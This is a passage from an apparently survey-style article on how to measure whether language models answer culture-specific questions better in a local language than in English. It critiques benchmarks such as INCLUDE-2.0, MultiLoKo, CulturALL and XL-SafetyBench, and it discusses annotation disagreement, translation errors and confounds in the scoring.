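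The original INCLUDE is hard to use for measuring the culture effect. It labels whole exams because labelling every question would have cost too much. It classes 34.4% of the questions as region-agnostic, 16.4% as cultural and 30.4% as "implicitly regional", a category for subjects such as business, where practices may differ between countries even if the theory does not. A question about basic accounting could therefore count as regional because of the exam it came from.

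The versions meant for everyday use also have few control questions. Running GPT-4o on the full collection cost more than $1,000, so Romanou and colleagues made two smaller versions. The larger has at most 500 regional questions and 50 science and mathematics questions per language, and the smaller has only regional questions. By the formula above, a language gap measured on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points.

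Finally, INCLUDE has no English version of its questions. Its "English prompt" has English instructions around a question in the original language, like the prompts Kmainasi and colleagues used for Arabic.

*INCLUDE-2.0* largely fixes these problems and comes closest to meeting all five requirements. It covers 91 languages and 86 countries, and GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and assigned it to one of four categories:

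| Category | What the answer depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Nothing local | Mathematics, physical laws |
| Region-conditional | Which country's rules apply | Speed limits, voting ages |
| Region-anchored | A well-documented fact about a place | Major historical events, famous people |
| Region-embedded | Knowledge found mainly in local sources | Folk customs, traditional instruments |

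The region-agnostic questions also come from local exams, so both sets of questions have native-language originals and English translations. Translation errors should then lower the English scores in both sets and partly cancel out when the sets are compared. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the errors in the two sets add up instead.

Not all of INCLUDE-2.0's English translations have been checked, and the number of questions ranges from 130 in Slovak to 24,102 in Persian, before they are divided into categories. Each country's questions also come from different exams, which vary in subject and difficulty. Researchers can therefore use the collection to compare a model's answers to the same questions in two languages, but not to find out whether the model knows more about Slovakia than about Iran.

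Another drawback of published exams is that models may have seen them in training. A model that memorised an Arabic exam and its answers may recognise a question in Arabic but not in a new English translation, which would raise the native-language score on cultural questions. MMLU was written in English, so memorising it would mainly raise the English score on the control questions. A study that combines such an exam with MMLU could therefore find a positive culture effect even if the model retrieved local facts equally well in both languages.

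### Comparing and combining datasets

Zhang and colleagues did combine the two. They took cultural questions in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Hindi and Greek from the regional exam collections, and in eight other languages from INCLUDE, then used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate them into English. As controls, they used the 2,058 agnostic questions from Global-MMLU in each language.

There are 1,000 cultural questions each in Chinese, Korean and Hindi, but only 75 in Polish and 73 in Japanese. By the same rough formula, the margin of error on one model's culture effect is about 4 percentage points for Chinese and 12 for Japanese. Testing about 80 models does little to reduce the uncertainty for Japanese, because they all answer the same 73 questions.

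The table compares the main datasets. The language counts include English if the dataset has it, except in the row for Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Languages | Size and format | Natively authored | English version | Culture-agnostic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BLEnD* | 13 | 15,000 short-answer questions, plus 37,557 multiple-choice in English only | Answers only; questions follow a shared template | Yes | No |
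| Ying and colleagues | 7 | 9,500 short-answer questions | As in *BLEnD* | Yes | No; American questions instead |
| *MultiLoKo* | 31 | Short-answer questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Global MMLU* | 42 | About 14,000 multiple-choice questions per language, 2,850 of them labelled | No | Yes, the original | Yes, 2,058 per language |
| *MuBench* | 61 | 3.9 million samples in several formats | No | Yes, the original | Partly; American content probably remains |
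| *INCLUDE* | 44 | 197,243 multiple-choice questions | Yes | No, only English instructions | Yes, labelled by exam |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | 91 | Over 220,000 multiple-choice questions | Yes | Yes, by GPT-5.5 | Yes, labelled by GPT-5.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13 | 6,093 cultural questions in all and 2,058 controls per language, multiple-choice | Cultural questions only | Yes, by Claude Sonnet 4, with human checks | Yes, from Global-MMLU |

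Pairing *BLEnD* with the controls from Global-MMLU would fill a gap in each, but it would also mix the effect of culture with that of the question format. *BLEnD*'s questions require short written answers, while Global-MMLU's are multiple choice with four options.

### Disagreement over what counts as cultural

All these designs depend on someone deciding which questions are cultural, and people don't always agree. Thellmann and colleagues hired three professional annotators per language to judge whether questions originally written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish were cultural, with 100 questions in each language. All three annotators agreed on 91% of the Estonian questions but only 65% of the Norwegian ones. This gap may be due more to the source of the questions than to the language, because the Estonian ones came from exams and the Norwegian ones from a public broadcaster's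 quizzes.

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.83 for Estonian but only 0.25 for Danish, although the Danish annotators were unanimous on 84% of questions. The majority judged 97 of the 100 Danish questions to be cultural. When almost every label is the same, chance alone would produce high agreement, so kappa can be low even if the annotators rarely differ.

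Annotators found it harder to agree on the kind of knowledge a question required. For 23 of the 500 questions, all three annotators gave different answers, and 13 of these were Lithuanian. In Singh and colleagues' study, annotators agreed unanimously about anatomy and disagreed most about Moral Scenarios, even though every sampled question from that subject went into the sensitive set.

When annotators disagree about a question, the voting rule can decide its label. Suppose one annotator marks a question as cultural, another as regional, and a third as neither. Under the rule for the full Global-MMLU sample, the question is culturally agnostic because no tag has half the votes. Under the rule for Global-MMLU Lite, it is culturally sensitive, because a question is agnostic only if more than half the annotators saw no need for special knowledge.

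Using a model to label the questions is cheaper, but its errors depend on where the questions come from. Thellmann and colleagues refined a prompt for GPT-5.2 on part of Global-MMLU Lite and tested it on other questions:

| | Overall accuracy | Cultural questions it identified | Agnostic questions it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217 Global-MMLU Lite questions | 73.3% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| 500 natively authored questions | 90.6% | 96.2% | 80.7% |

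GPT-5.2 missed more than a third of the English-origin questions that people had labelled as sensitive. While refining the prompt, the team found that GPT-5.2 tended to overlook Western philosophical terms and unstated American settings. On the native questions, it made the opposite mistake more often, labelling agnostic questions as cultural.

Agnostic questions mislabelled as cultural shrink the measured culture effect. The annotators judged that about a tenth of the native questions GPT-5.2 labelled as cultural were agnostic. At that rate, a true effect of ten points would appear as about nine. American questions mistakenly left in the control set could inflate the measured effect, because they would widen the English advantage on the control questions if English gives better access to American facts.

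For *INCLUDE-2.0*, two annotators checked a sample of 100 questions, using the English translations. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on a question's category about as often as they agreed with each other (79.5% of the time on average, compared with 76%). But the sample had at most one question per language in each category, so it can't show whether the labels are less reliable in some languages than in others.

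The definition of the region-embedded category also partly builds in the result the category is used to test. GPT-5.5 was told to put a fact about a place in this category if English-language and other widely available sources seldom cover it. Models learn mostly from such sources, so they are likely to do worse on these questions almost by definition. INCLUDE-2.0 acknowledges this and calls for an independent measure of how widely each fact is documented.

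For the final selection, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers judge whether each question required local knowledge and rate its English translation from 1 to 3. The team kept only questions that required local knowledge and had the top translation rating. Reviewers gave the lowest rating to 7% of the Nepali translations and none of the Telugu ones. Where no author spoke the language natively, the team hired a reviewer for about two hours per language. A reviewer with 1,000 questions would have about seven seconds to read each one in both languages and make both judgements.

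## Translating the questions

Measuring a language gap requires the same question in two languages, so at least one version is nearly always a translation. A fluent translation can still change the meaning of the question. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) proposes a standard it calls an evaluation contract. The translated question must keep the original meaning, the correct answer, the differences between the answer options, and any wording that must stay unchanged, such as a formula. The team had leading models translate science questions with a generic prompt. The translations were mostly fluent, but they could weaken words such as "except", "not" and "least", or make opposite answer options too similar to tell apart.

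### How a translation changes the question

Some terms have no equivalent in the other language. For *BHASA* (2023), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, Leong, Susanto and colleagues had native speakers translate the instructions into Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil. One task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the usual words for this ("premise", "hypothesis", "entailment") did not translate well. The team replaced them in every language, including English, with plain wording such as "If X is true, Y must be true". Plain wording works for instructions, but not for a question about a custom that only has a local name. An English reader may not recognize the spelling if the translator keeps the name, but explaining it may give away the answer.

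Replacing a local institution with a familiar foreign one is riskier. If a translator turns the German Abitur into "A-levels", the question is now about a British exam, and the German answer may be wrong.

Translation can also erase levels of politeness. To put the instruction "please answer with a single letter A or B" into Tamil, Leong and colleagues had to choose between *patilali*, which addresses the model informally, and *patilaliyunkal*, which is more respectful. Two other forms, common in written instructions, make answering more of an obligation. All four become "answer" in English. A Tamil question about whether someone spoke properly to an elder could therefore lose the detail needed to answer it.

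Indirectness poses a similar problem. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. and replies 「可能です」 ("It is possible") to signal hesitation. A literal translation sounds like a yes. Tenzer and colleagues recommend translating the intended meaning, which is sensible for an email. But in a test of whether a model understands Japanese indirectness, that translation would reveal the answer.

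Grammar can give the answer away too. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, found this example in the Ukrainian part of MuBench:

| Version | Sentence to complete with "blanket" (ковдра) or "bed" (ліжко) |
|---|---|
| Meaning in English | They worried that the wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but the _ was not ruined. |
| Last clause in MuBench's Ukrainian | … але _ не **було** зіпсовано. |
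| Last clause, corrected | … але _ не **бу(-в/-ла/-ло/-ли)** зіпсовано. |

The verb *було* is neuter, and so is the word for "bed", while the word for "blanket" is feminine, so a model can choose the right answer, "bed", from the grammar alone. The corrected version lists all the possible endings, which removes the clue but produces a sentence that nobody would normally write.

Other errors are only a word or two long. The first three below come from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), which found models answering the English version correctly and the translation incorrectly. The last comes from Yukhymenko and colleagues.

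| Language | English | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Wrong | Faux ("false") | A moral judgement becomes a factual one |
| Danish | shorter distance | kortere tid ("shorter time") | A question about stopping distance becomes one about stopping time |
| Slovene | feet, cubic feet | metra, kubična metra ("metres, cubic metres") | The calculation no longer works |
| Ukrainian | Only I (the Roman numeral) | Тільки я ("only me") | The option no longer refers to statement I |

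Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how much such errors lower accuracy. They took three English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had put into 20 European languages, had GPT-5.2 mark the errors in a sample, and compared the marks with eight models' answers. Accuracy was 6.8 percentage points lower on translations with a marked error, after allowing for whether the model had solved the English original. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of cases, so the average loss across the whole sample was about 4.3 points.

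This is a correlation, and GPT-5.2's marks agreed only moderately with those of professional translators. But 4.3 points is also the smallest native-language advantage that INCLUDE-2.0 reported for a frontier model on region-specific questions. INCLUDE-2.0 translated those questions from local languages into English with a newer translator, so the loss there may be smaller. If the loss is not smaller, it could account for that whole advantage.

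### Translationese

A translation with no errors can still sound translated. This unnatural wording, called translationese, could raise or lower scores. Traces of English might help a model trained mostly on English, while awkward phrasing might cause errors in one that handles the language well.

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, looked for such effects in OpenAI's Chinese translation of MMLU. They first compared six models' scores on it with the same models' scores on the Chinese exam questions in INCLUDE. For each of three GPT models, the two scores were within 3 points of each other. Two Chinese models did worse on the translated questions, DeepSeek by 7.8 points and Qwen-Max by 12.5, but a third, GLM-4.5, showed no clear difference. The two sets contain different questions, so the Chinese models may just be more familiar with Chinese exams.

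In their second test, DeepSeek rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. The average score of five models rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +7.1. It rose by 10.3 points on questions labelled as having many traces of English and fell by 1.5 on those labelled as having few.

Lin and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that translationese matters for some questions. However, they labeled the questions based on the models' scores, not the wording. The first group contained questions that all three GPT models had solved in English but at least one had failed in Chinese. The second contained questions that all three had solved in both languages. Whatever the rewriting did, those models' scores had room to rise in the first group but could only fall in the second. A fairer test would have bilingual readers pick out the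 unnatural questions without seeing any scores.

There is little evidence that translationese alone changes average scores in English and Chinese by more than a few points. The effect may be different in languages with weaker machine translation.

### Local and translated questions in 31 languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev built *MultiLoKo* partly to measure what translation does to a test. They started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages and proceeded as follows:

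1. Annotators rated how local each topic was, and the team dropped those known internationally.
2. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer.
3. Other native speakers reviewed the questions, and two more people answered each one. If either disagreed with the original answer, the team discarded the question.
4. Human translators put the questions from the 30 other languages into English, and the English questions into all 30. Google Translate did the same.

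The published results use half of the questions, 250 per language. They allow three comparisons.

The first comparison uses the same local question in its own language and in English to measure the language gap on culture-specific questions. Averaged over the 30 languages, the gap was +6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, +6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and +3.1 for GPT-4o. For Gemini, it ranged from about −10 to +16 across languages.

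The second comparison sets local questions against English questions translated into the same language. These are different questions, and a model's scores on them differed by up to 22 points in a single language. The differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the average difference for the three models above was under one point. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the source of the questions hardly mattered, and could choose the wrong languages to improve. The ranking of the models did not change.

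The third compares human and machine translations of the same questions. Every model scored lower on average with machine translation, by 4.4 points for Gemini, 4.5 for GPT-4o and 5.8 for Llama 3.1 405B. The largest loss in a single language was 22 points, but average scores in Russian, Swedish and Urdu were higher with machine translation. With 250 questions, a difference of a few points in one language could be chance, but a loss in all eleven models is less likely to be.

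The loss from machine translation was therefore about as large as the native-language advantage for two of these three models, and larger for GPT-4o. Researchers who machine-translate local questions into English could mistake this loss for a native-language advantage, unless translation into English is much more reliable than translation out of it.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it preserves | What it can break |
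|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The content, with the same procedure for every language | Negation, units, grammar and links between a question and its options, probably most in languages the translator knows least |
| Human translation | The meaning, including much that depends on context | Difficulty, if the translator explains a local term; consistency between translators |
| Machine translation corrected by native speakers | Most of the meaning, at lower cost | Fluent errors that the reviewer misses |
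| Cultural adaptation | Natural wording and a familiar setting | The identity of the question, and sometimes its answer |

Human translation is usually the safest choice, but it needs checking too. In XCOPA, a professionally translated test of causal reasoning, half the questions are meant to ask for the cause of an event and half for its effect. Leong and colleagues found that all 500 questions in the Thai version asked for the effect. Five of the eleven languages had errors of this kind, although the dataset's annotators had agreed almost perfectly.

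Newer machine translation can match human work on some tests. Yukhymenko and colleagues had a model produce several translations of each question and then combine or rank them. For Bulgarian, they compared the new translations with an older version made with professional translators. Four models scored an average of about 2.5 points higher on the new translation of a science test, but about 2.5 points lower on the new translation of WinoGrande, the test with the bed and the blanket. A higher score doesn't prove that a translation is better, since grammar that gives away the answer also raises scores.

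Correction by native speakers improves only the text they check. The Global-MMLU questions that Zhang and colleagues used as culture-agnostic controls were translated with Google Translate, and according to Yukhymenko and colleagues, people corrected only about 20% of the translated text. The questions and answer options were also translated separately, which left grammatical mismatches between them in languages such as Ukrainian.

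Cultural adaptation goes further than translation by changing the setting to suit the reader. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a perfect adaptation as one that the target reader recognises at once and can't misunderstand. Adapting a question this way would stop it from testing whether a model knows an unfamiliar custom. If a translator adapts "At what age do children start preschool in China?" for American readers, it becomes a question about the United States.

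Adaptation can distort the comparison even for culture-agnostic questions, where changing rupees to dollars leaves the arithmetic the same. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) found that putting local names and other local references into maths problems shifted models' scores, even though the problems stayed in English. Its automated system also mistook some organisations for people, and sometimes replaced a school with another kind of organisation. To measure a language gap, it is better to keep the same names and currency in both versions.

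Models are also poor judges of adapted text. In *DIWALI* (2025), a study of adaptation for India, they rated cultural relevance about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than human raters, perhaps because they gave too much credit for swapping names. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), which examined how three models adapted 60 maths problems, recommends human review but warns that subtle errors are harder to spot in fluent, plausible text.

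### Checks a tester can run

Native speakers who also know English well should compare the two versions of every question, including the answer options. Zhang and colleagues gave their top rating only to translations that preserved the meaning and left the question answerable. A stricter check is to have the reviewer answer the translated question before seeing the official answer, as the annotators for *MultiLoKo* did with the original questions.

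A model is a weak substitute for this review. In the rewriting experiment by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o approved all 119 rewritten questions. One author then checked 50 of them and rejected one, which no longer included the list of statements it asked about. A second person rejected four.

Back-translation can cover more questions. For a question written in Hindi, the tester translates the English version back into Hindi and gives the model both Hindi versions. If the model scores lower on the back-translated version, at least one of the two translations lost something, but the score doesn't show which. Lin and colleagues did this from English to Chinese and back, and three GPT models scored 2.2 points lower on average. When they left out a model that often returned no readable answer, the drop was no longer clearly different from zero. A separate check of whether the right answer had the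 same position in both versions found two history questions, out of 228, whose Chinese and English versions were unrelated.

Back-translation can miss errors. "Тільки я" can come back into English as "Only I", which matches the original exactly and hides the error. Back-translation also removes the clue in the Ukrainian verb's gender, because English verbs have no gender.

Another safeguard is to name the country in both versions. The tester can also run both without the name. If the language gap is much smaller when the country is named, the English version without the name probably didn't make clear which country the question was about.

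Finally, testers should drop each rejected question from both versions and report how many they dropped, in which languages and on which topics. Lin and colleagues excluded 15 of 228 MMLU questions, and 13 of 100 from a reading test, because the back-translation shared too little wording with the original. Even a few exclusions can change the result. When they also dropped three of 49 questions that only the second reviewer had rejected, the estimated benefit of rewriting fell from 2.2 points to 0.9. Questions with untranslatable local terms are also the most likely to fail review, so strict filtering can leave a set that is less culturally specific than the original.

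Several patterns in the results point to a translation fault:

- The translated version scores lower whichever language it is in. This can imitate a culture effect if the cultural questions and the controls were translated in opposite directions.
- Most of the loss comes from a few questions that nearly all models get right in the original and wrong in translation.
- Models agree on the same wrong answer, and it is the right answer to the mistranslated question, such as a volume calculated in metres.
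- The gap closes when a bilingual speaker corrects the translation.
- Weak models do better on the translation than on the original, which suggests a giveaway.

Weak proficiency should instead spread the losses over many questions and vary with how well each model knows the language. The distinction isn't perfect. Many models can also fail the same question because the fact is hard to retrieve in English, so someone who reads both languages still has to check those questions.

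Questions originally written in English help rule out bad translation as the cause of a gap in scores. In *MultiLoKo*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to score 24 points higher on local questions in the local languages than on the same questions translated into English. Bad translation was probably not the cause, because the model also scored only 4.8% on questions originally written in English. In English, it had reasoned at length instead of giving the short answer that the scoring required.

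## Comparing scores on cultural questions with known answers

Researchers who have measured the language gap on cultural questions disagree about which language scores higher. Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between languages, models and tasks. The rest probably comes from how each team worded its questions and marked the answers.

### Short questions about everyday life

Ying and colleagues found some of the largest advantages for the local language. Their questions all name the country. The eight models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Bloomz-7B, a small open model from 2022. Each had to give a single answer without explaining it. The average gaps on local questions were:

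| Questions about | Local language | Local-language score minus English score |
|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese | +8.8 |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | +15.7 |
| Iran | Persian | −0.95 |

With 500 questions for each combination of language and country, the margin of error is about 4.5 points. The Chinese and Indonesian gaps are much larger than that, but the Persian gap is too small to distinguish from zero. Ying and colleagues attribute the Persian result to models like Bloomz-7B, which was trained on little or no Persian. This is plausible because one weak model can substantially change an average of eight. For example, if Bloomz-7B had lost 40 points in Persian, the other seven would have gained 4.6 points on average.

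The models were not generally better in Chinese or Indonesian than in English. On a translated version of MMLU, three of the eight scored 9 to 14.5 points lower in those languages. Even when asked in Spanish, seven of the eight did better on questions about the United States than on the matching questions about Spain. Llama-3-8B scored 74.5 on the questions about the United States and 58.9 on those about Spain, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differed by only one point. Comparing Spanish-language questions about Spain with English-language questions about the United States could have made this gap look like a weakness in Spanish.

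The marking method could also explain differences in scores between languages. An answer earns a point only if it matches one on a list. The list in the country's own language contains the wordings that local people gave, while the other list contains translations of them by reviewers or GPT-4o.

Suppose many Indonesians name *kerupuk* as a snack and the English answer list has "crackers". A model that answers "prawn chips" in English has named the right snack but gets no point. Such mismatches would make each country's own language look better, including English for the United States. Ying and colleagues found that pattern, with models doing best in English on the American questions. They had four researchers check 100 of GPT-4o's translations, and 97.8% received full marks. But the researchers checked for accurate translation and consistent format, and a list can meet both standards and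 still omit reasonable answers.

Bilingual speakers could settle this with little work by marking a sample of answers for meaning, without using the lists. It would make sense to start with the Indonesian questions. Their gap is almost twice the Chinese one, and differences in access to knowledge don't obviously explain this, because the models probably saw much more Chinese than Indonesian text in training.

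Myung and colleagues used the same kind of marking for *BLEnD* and found that models did better in the local language for countries with a high- or mid-resource language, and better in English for countries with a low-resource one. Weak proficiency in the local language can explain the English advantage, but the lists can't easily explain it, since they should favour the local language there too. GPT-4.1's results on the later version of the benchmark fit the proficiency explanation. It scored much higher in French than in English on questions about France, and much lower in Irish than in English on questions about Ireland.

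### Scenarios that leave out the country

The 2,610 items in *CulturALL* are harder. Each describes a situation and asks a question that depends on local knowledge. To answer one of the Chinese items, a model has to work out which festival falls in late August, recall its customs, and know what different flowers symbolise. The items cover 51 countries and regions in 14 languages. Most answers are a few words or a letter, and GPT-4o marks them right or wrong.

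The team tested 15 combinations of model and settings but compared prompt languages in only one, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its strongest reasoning setting and web search. The model got 44.48% right in the original languages and 36.40% in English translations by GPT-4o. The 8.08-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, as the margin of error is about 2 points. The team explains the gap by saying that the native language reflects a scenario's cultural context, and that translation dilutes it.

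A simpler possibility is that the English versions no longer show which country the question is about. The guidelines required annotators to leave out explicit hints that would let a model answer without cultural knowledge. Annotators also had to make easy items harder, and one suggested method was to delete context that helped models. The language of the prompt may then be the main clue to where the scenario takes place. The dataset's country labels also depended on language, because GPT-4o was prompted to infer the country from the text "and its written language".

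As with the Greek driving-test question, a model given the English version may then answer with another country's rule and be marked wrong, even if it could recall the right rule equally well in both languages. Naming the country in both versions would show how much of the eight points comes from this.

Web search also complicates the comparison. Turning it on raised Gemini's score on the original native-language prompts from 37.89% to 44.48%. In English, Gemini scored 36.40% with search on, slightly below its native-language score with search off. English queries may have led to pages that didn't help, in which case the two languages would have been nearly level without search. Or Gemini may already have been much worse in English, and search helped in both languages. The missing score for English with search off would distinguish between these explanations. The team could also have compared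 languages with GPT-5, which scored 37.59% without search.

The team removed every item that all 15 settings answered correctly in the original language, which probably made the gap look smaller than it is. By definition, Gemini got all the removed items right in the original language, and it could only have done as well or worse on them in English. Keeping them would have widened the gap in number of questions or left it unchanged, although the percentage gap would also depend on the total number of items.

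Some of the original versions are also not the work of native speakers. Chinese annotators who had studied Korean, Japanese, Spanish and English wrote or checked the items in those languages. GPT-4o drafted some items from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, after translating the posts into other languages. If natural wording were the main reason for the native-language advantage, the advantage should be smaller for these items than for those that native speakers wrote from experience. The team reports only one average gap for the whole set, so this prediction remains untested.

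### Customs, opinions and proverbs

Guo and colleagues let models answer freely. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it agreed with a human-written reference. The questions cover the same five types as the team's web searches: entities, opinions, social norms, common sense, and literacy, which includes proverbs, slang and the language itself.

Models generally did better in the local language than in English. The advantage was larger for Chinese than for Arabic or Japanese, and larger for literacy questions than for common-sense questions.

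The web searches showed a related pattern, with English doing better only on norms and common sense. Page quality also varied by type of question. In the main search test, the best page for each question scored an average of 6.53 out of 10 for Chinese literacy but 2.69 for Chinese social norms. For Arab culture, the averages were 7.19 and 2.31. The lower scores for norms fit the reporting-bias explanation.

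This account explains the differences between types of question better than the differences between languages. If the models simply reflected what is on the web, Arabic should have had at least as large an advantage as Chinese, since Arabic literacy questions had the best pages, but its advantage was smaller. For Japanese, pages on literacy (2.97) were hardly better than pages on norms (2.63).

The literacy result is also the least informative about access to cultural knowledge, because a question about slang is partly a question about the language. One example is the meaning of *laowai* when Chinese speakers use it for foreigners. In a Chinese prompt, the word appears as people write it, 老外, a form that probably occurs thousands of times in the model's training data. A native-language advantage is almost inevitable on such questions. The results for norms and common sense are better evidence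 of whether prompting in the local language helps a model recall facts about a society, and they showed a smaller advantage.

GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers. But the native speakers rated answers in the local languages, so the correlation doesn't show whether GPT-4o is equally strict with English answers. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. However, many of the questions name the country, so a missing country cue is a less likely explanation here than in CulturALL.

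### Noticing a taboo that nobody asked about

A model that can describe a custom may still fail to mention it when it is relevant. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with requests that contain a cultural mistake as a minor detail. In one Turkish scenario, the user asks for help with something else and mentions a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. The model passes if it recognises the problem. Each country has 100 scenarios, five for each of 20 local taboos, customs or laws.

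For seven countries, the team gave the scenarios to ten leading models in both the local language and English. The averages were almost identical, at 47.48% in the local languages and 47.54% in English. But the countries differed:

| Countries | Local-language score minus English score |
|---|---|
| Spain, France, Germany | +0.9 to +6.3 |
| Türkiye, South Korea, India, Japan | −4.2 to −1.3 |

Choi and colleagues suggest that much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing and academic work, is in English, so an English prompt might reach it better, even for a language with plenty of text. They call this a suggestive observation, which seems right given how small the differences are (a gap of 0.9 points is nine answers in a thousand).

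The perfect split between European and non-European countries gives a p-value of 0.029, meaning chance alone would produce such a split about 3% of the time. This test treats a gap of 0.9 points the same as one of 6.3. If a single country had fallen on the other side, the p-value would have been 0.14.

The models' proficiency in each language explains the split equally well. The team also gave the ten models 500 questions from Global-MMLU in each language. Apart from English, the models scored highest in Spanish (87.7%), German (86.2%) and French (86.0%), the three languages with a local advantage. Japanese, Hindi, Turkish and Korean ranged from 85.8% down to 84.4%. French and Japanese are only 0.2 points apart, so this evidence is not decisive, but seven countries are too few to choose between the two explanations.

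The instructions may also have affected the results. In all evaluations, a system message (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) told the model to reply in the country's main language. If the English runs included this message, a model given a scenario in English also received an instruction such as "Always respond in Hindi". That would have hinted at the country and made the two conditions more alike. It would also have meant that the judge, GPT-5.2, didn't have to compare replies in different languages. GPT-5.2 agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of a sample of 350 replies, so a modest difference in its accuracy between the two sets of replies would be enough to create or hide gaps of this size.

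The models probably had the knowledge they needed in most of the cases they failed on this test. When the team asked about the same 200 taboos and customs in short, direct requests, the models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time, compared with 49.9% in the longer scenarios. Grok-4.20 fell from 83.9% to 25.4%, while GPT-5.4, which had almost the same score on the direct requests, fell only to 64.4%. The scenarios differ from the direct requests in both length and task, so several things could have caused the drop. But if models usually have the knowledge and fail to bring it up, changing the language of the prompt has less room to improve their answers.

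### Guessing what someone feels

A scene with white lanterns may suggest mourning to people in East Asia and a peaceful or festive evening to people elsewhere. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from situations like this one. The text is the same in seven languages, but the right answer can differ by language. At least five native speakers of each language chose from 14 emotions, and the majority choice became the answer for that language. Each language has 1,166 text-only items and 400 items with an image.

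On the text-only items, 15 of the 17 models scored highest in English. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 61.79% right in English and 29.60% in Japanese. This 32-point gap can't be attributed to language alone, because the correct answers also changed. They were based on how English speakers would feel in the English set and how Japanese speakers would feel in the Japanese set. Questions about how Japanese speakers would feel may be harder for the model in any language.

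A more useful test kept the Japanese answers and changed the language of the prompt. On the items with images, Gemma3-27B scored:

| Prompt language | Accuracy on Japanese data |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 30.46% |
| Arabic | 39.30% |
| English | 44.14% |

With 400 items, the margin of error is about 5 points, so Japanese was clearly the worst of the three. Dai and colleagues conclude that using the matching language doesn't ensure a culturally appropriate reading of emotions and may make it worse.

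The Arabic score suggests that the problem had little to do with Japanese culture. Arabic should not help a model understand how Japanese people feel about an image, so something about the Japanese prompts probably lowered the score. Perhaps only the instruction changed language, since the benchmark treats it as separate from the story and the question, and the scores are all for Japanese data. If so, the test resembles the one by Kmainasi and colleagues, in which the Arabic tweets stayed the same and English instructions worked better. The names of the emotions could also have lowered the score, since a model given them in Japanese may distinguish "contentment" from "relief" differently from the Japanese annotators.

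The choice of situations adds some noise. To find situations where cultures differ, the team had three models predict the emotion in every language and kept those where the predictions differed. People then supplied the final answers. But a model can give different answers in Japanese and English because it misread the Japanese, so the method may favour situations that are confusing in some languages as well as those where cultures do differ. Two of the three models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the 17 tested.

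### Recognising another country's stereotypes

In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) asked models whether people in a named country would recognise a statement as a common stereotype. The statements come from a collection of 728, labelled by people in different parts of the world. All of them are stereotypes somewhere, so a model has to be able to tell where each one is familiar, not just spot a sweeping claim about a group. For example, a certain belief about Mexicans is familiar in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China.

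The team tested three small open models, one each from North America, Europe and Asia, along with GPT-5.2. Each model judged the statements for the United States, the Netherlands and China, with prompts in English, Dutch and Chinese. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and country, a language other than the country's own gave the better result.

This is close to chance. With three prompt languages, a random winner would be one of the two foreign languages two-thirds of the time, or in 8 of 12 cases. The team found that models generally did better with prompts in Dutch or Chinese than in English, but that result includes prompts about American stereotypes, for which English is the local language.

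Changes in how readily the models say yes may explain much of this. All of them labelled too many statements as stereotypes. The table shows how often two of them correctly rejected statements that people in the United States do not recognise:

| Model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.0% | 7.7% |

A Chinese prompt made Mistral much more willing to reject such statements and made GPT-5.2 less willing. Better access to American culture seems unlikely to explain either change, and a missing cue can't explain them because Spliethöver and colleagues name the country in every prompt. The language seems to have raised Mistral's threshold for saying yes and lowered GPT-5.2's. Studies with yes-or-no questions should therefore report both kinds of error, since a shift in the threshold can raise the overall score even if the model knows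 no more.

### What separates the results

The table puts these results next to those from INCLUDE-2.0. The resource levels are approximate. A plus sign means that scores were higher in the local language.

| Study | Language and resource level | Models | Task | Country named | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Chinese (high) | Eight, small to leading | Short factual answers | Yes | +8.8 |
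| Ying and colleagues | Indonesian (middle) | Same | Same | Yes | +15.7 |
| Ying and colleagues | Persian (middle) | Same | Same | Yes | −0.95 |
| Myung and colleagues | High and middle | Various | Short factual answers | Yes | Local language ahead |
| Myung and colleagues | Low | Various | Same | Yes | English ahead |
| INCLUDE-2.0 | 91 languages, all levels | Four frontier models | Multiple-choice exam questions | Yes | +4.3 to +9.7 |
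| INCLUDE-2.0 | Same | 20 open-weight models | Same | Yes | English ahead for 18, by up to 11.0 |
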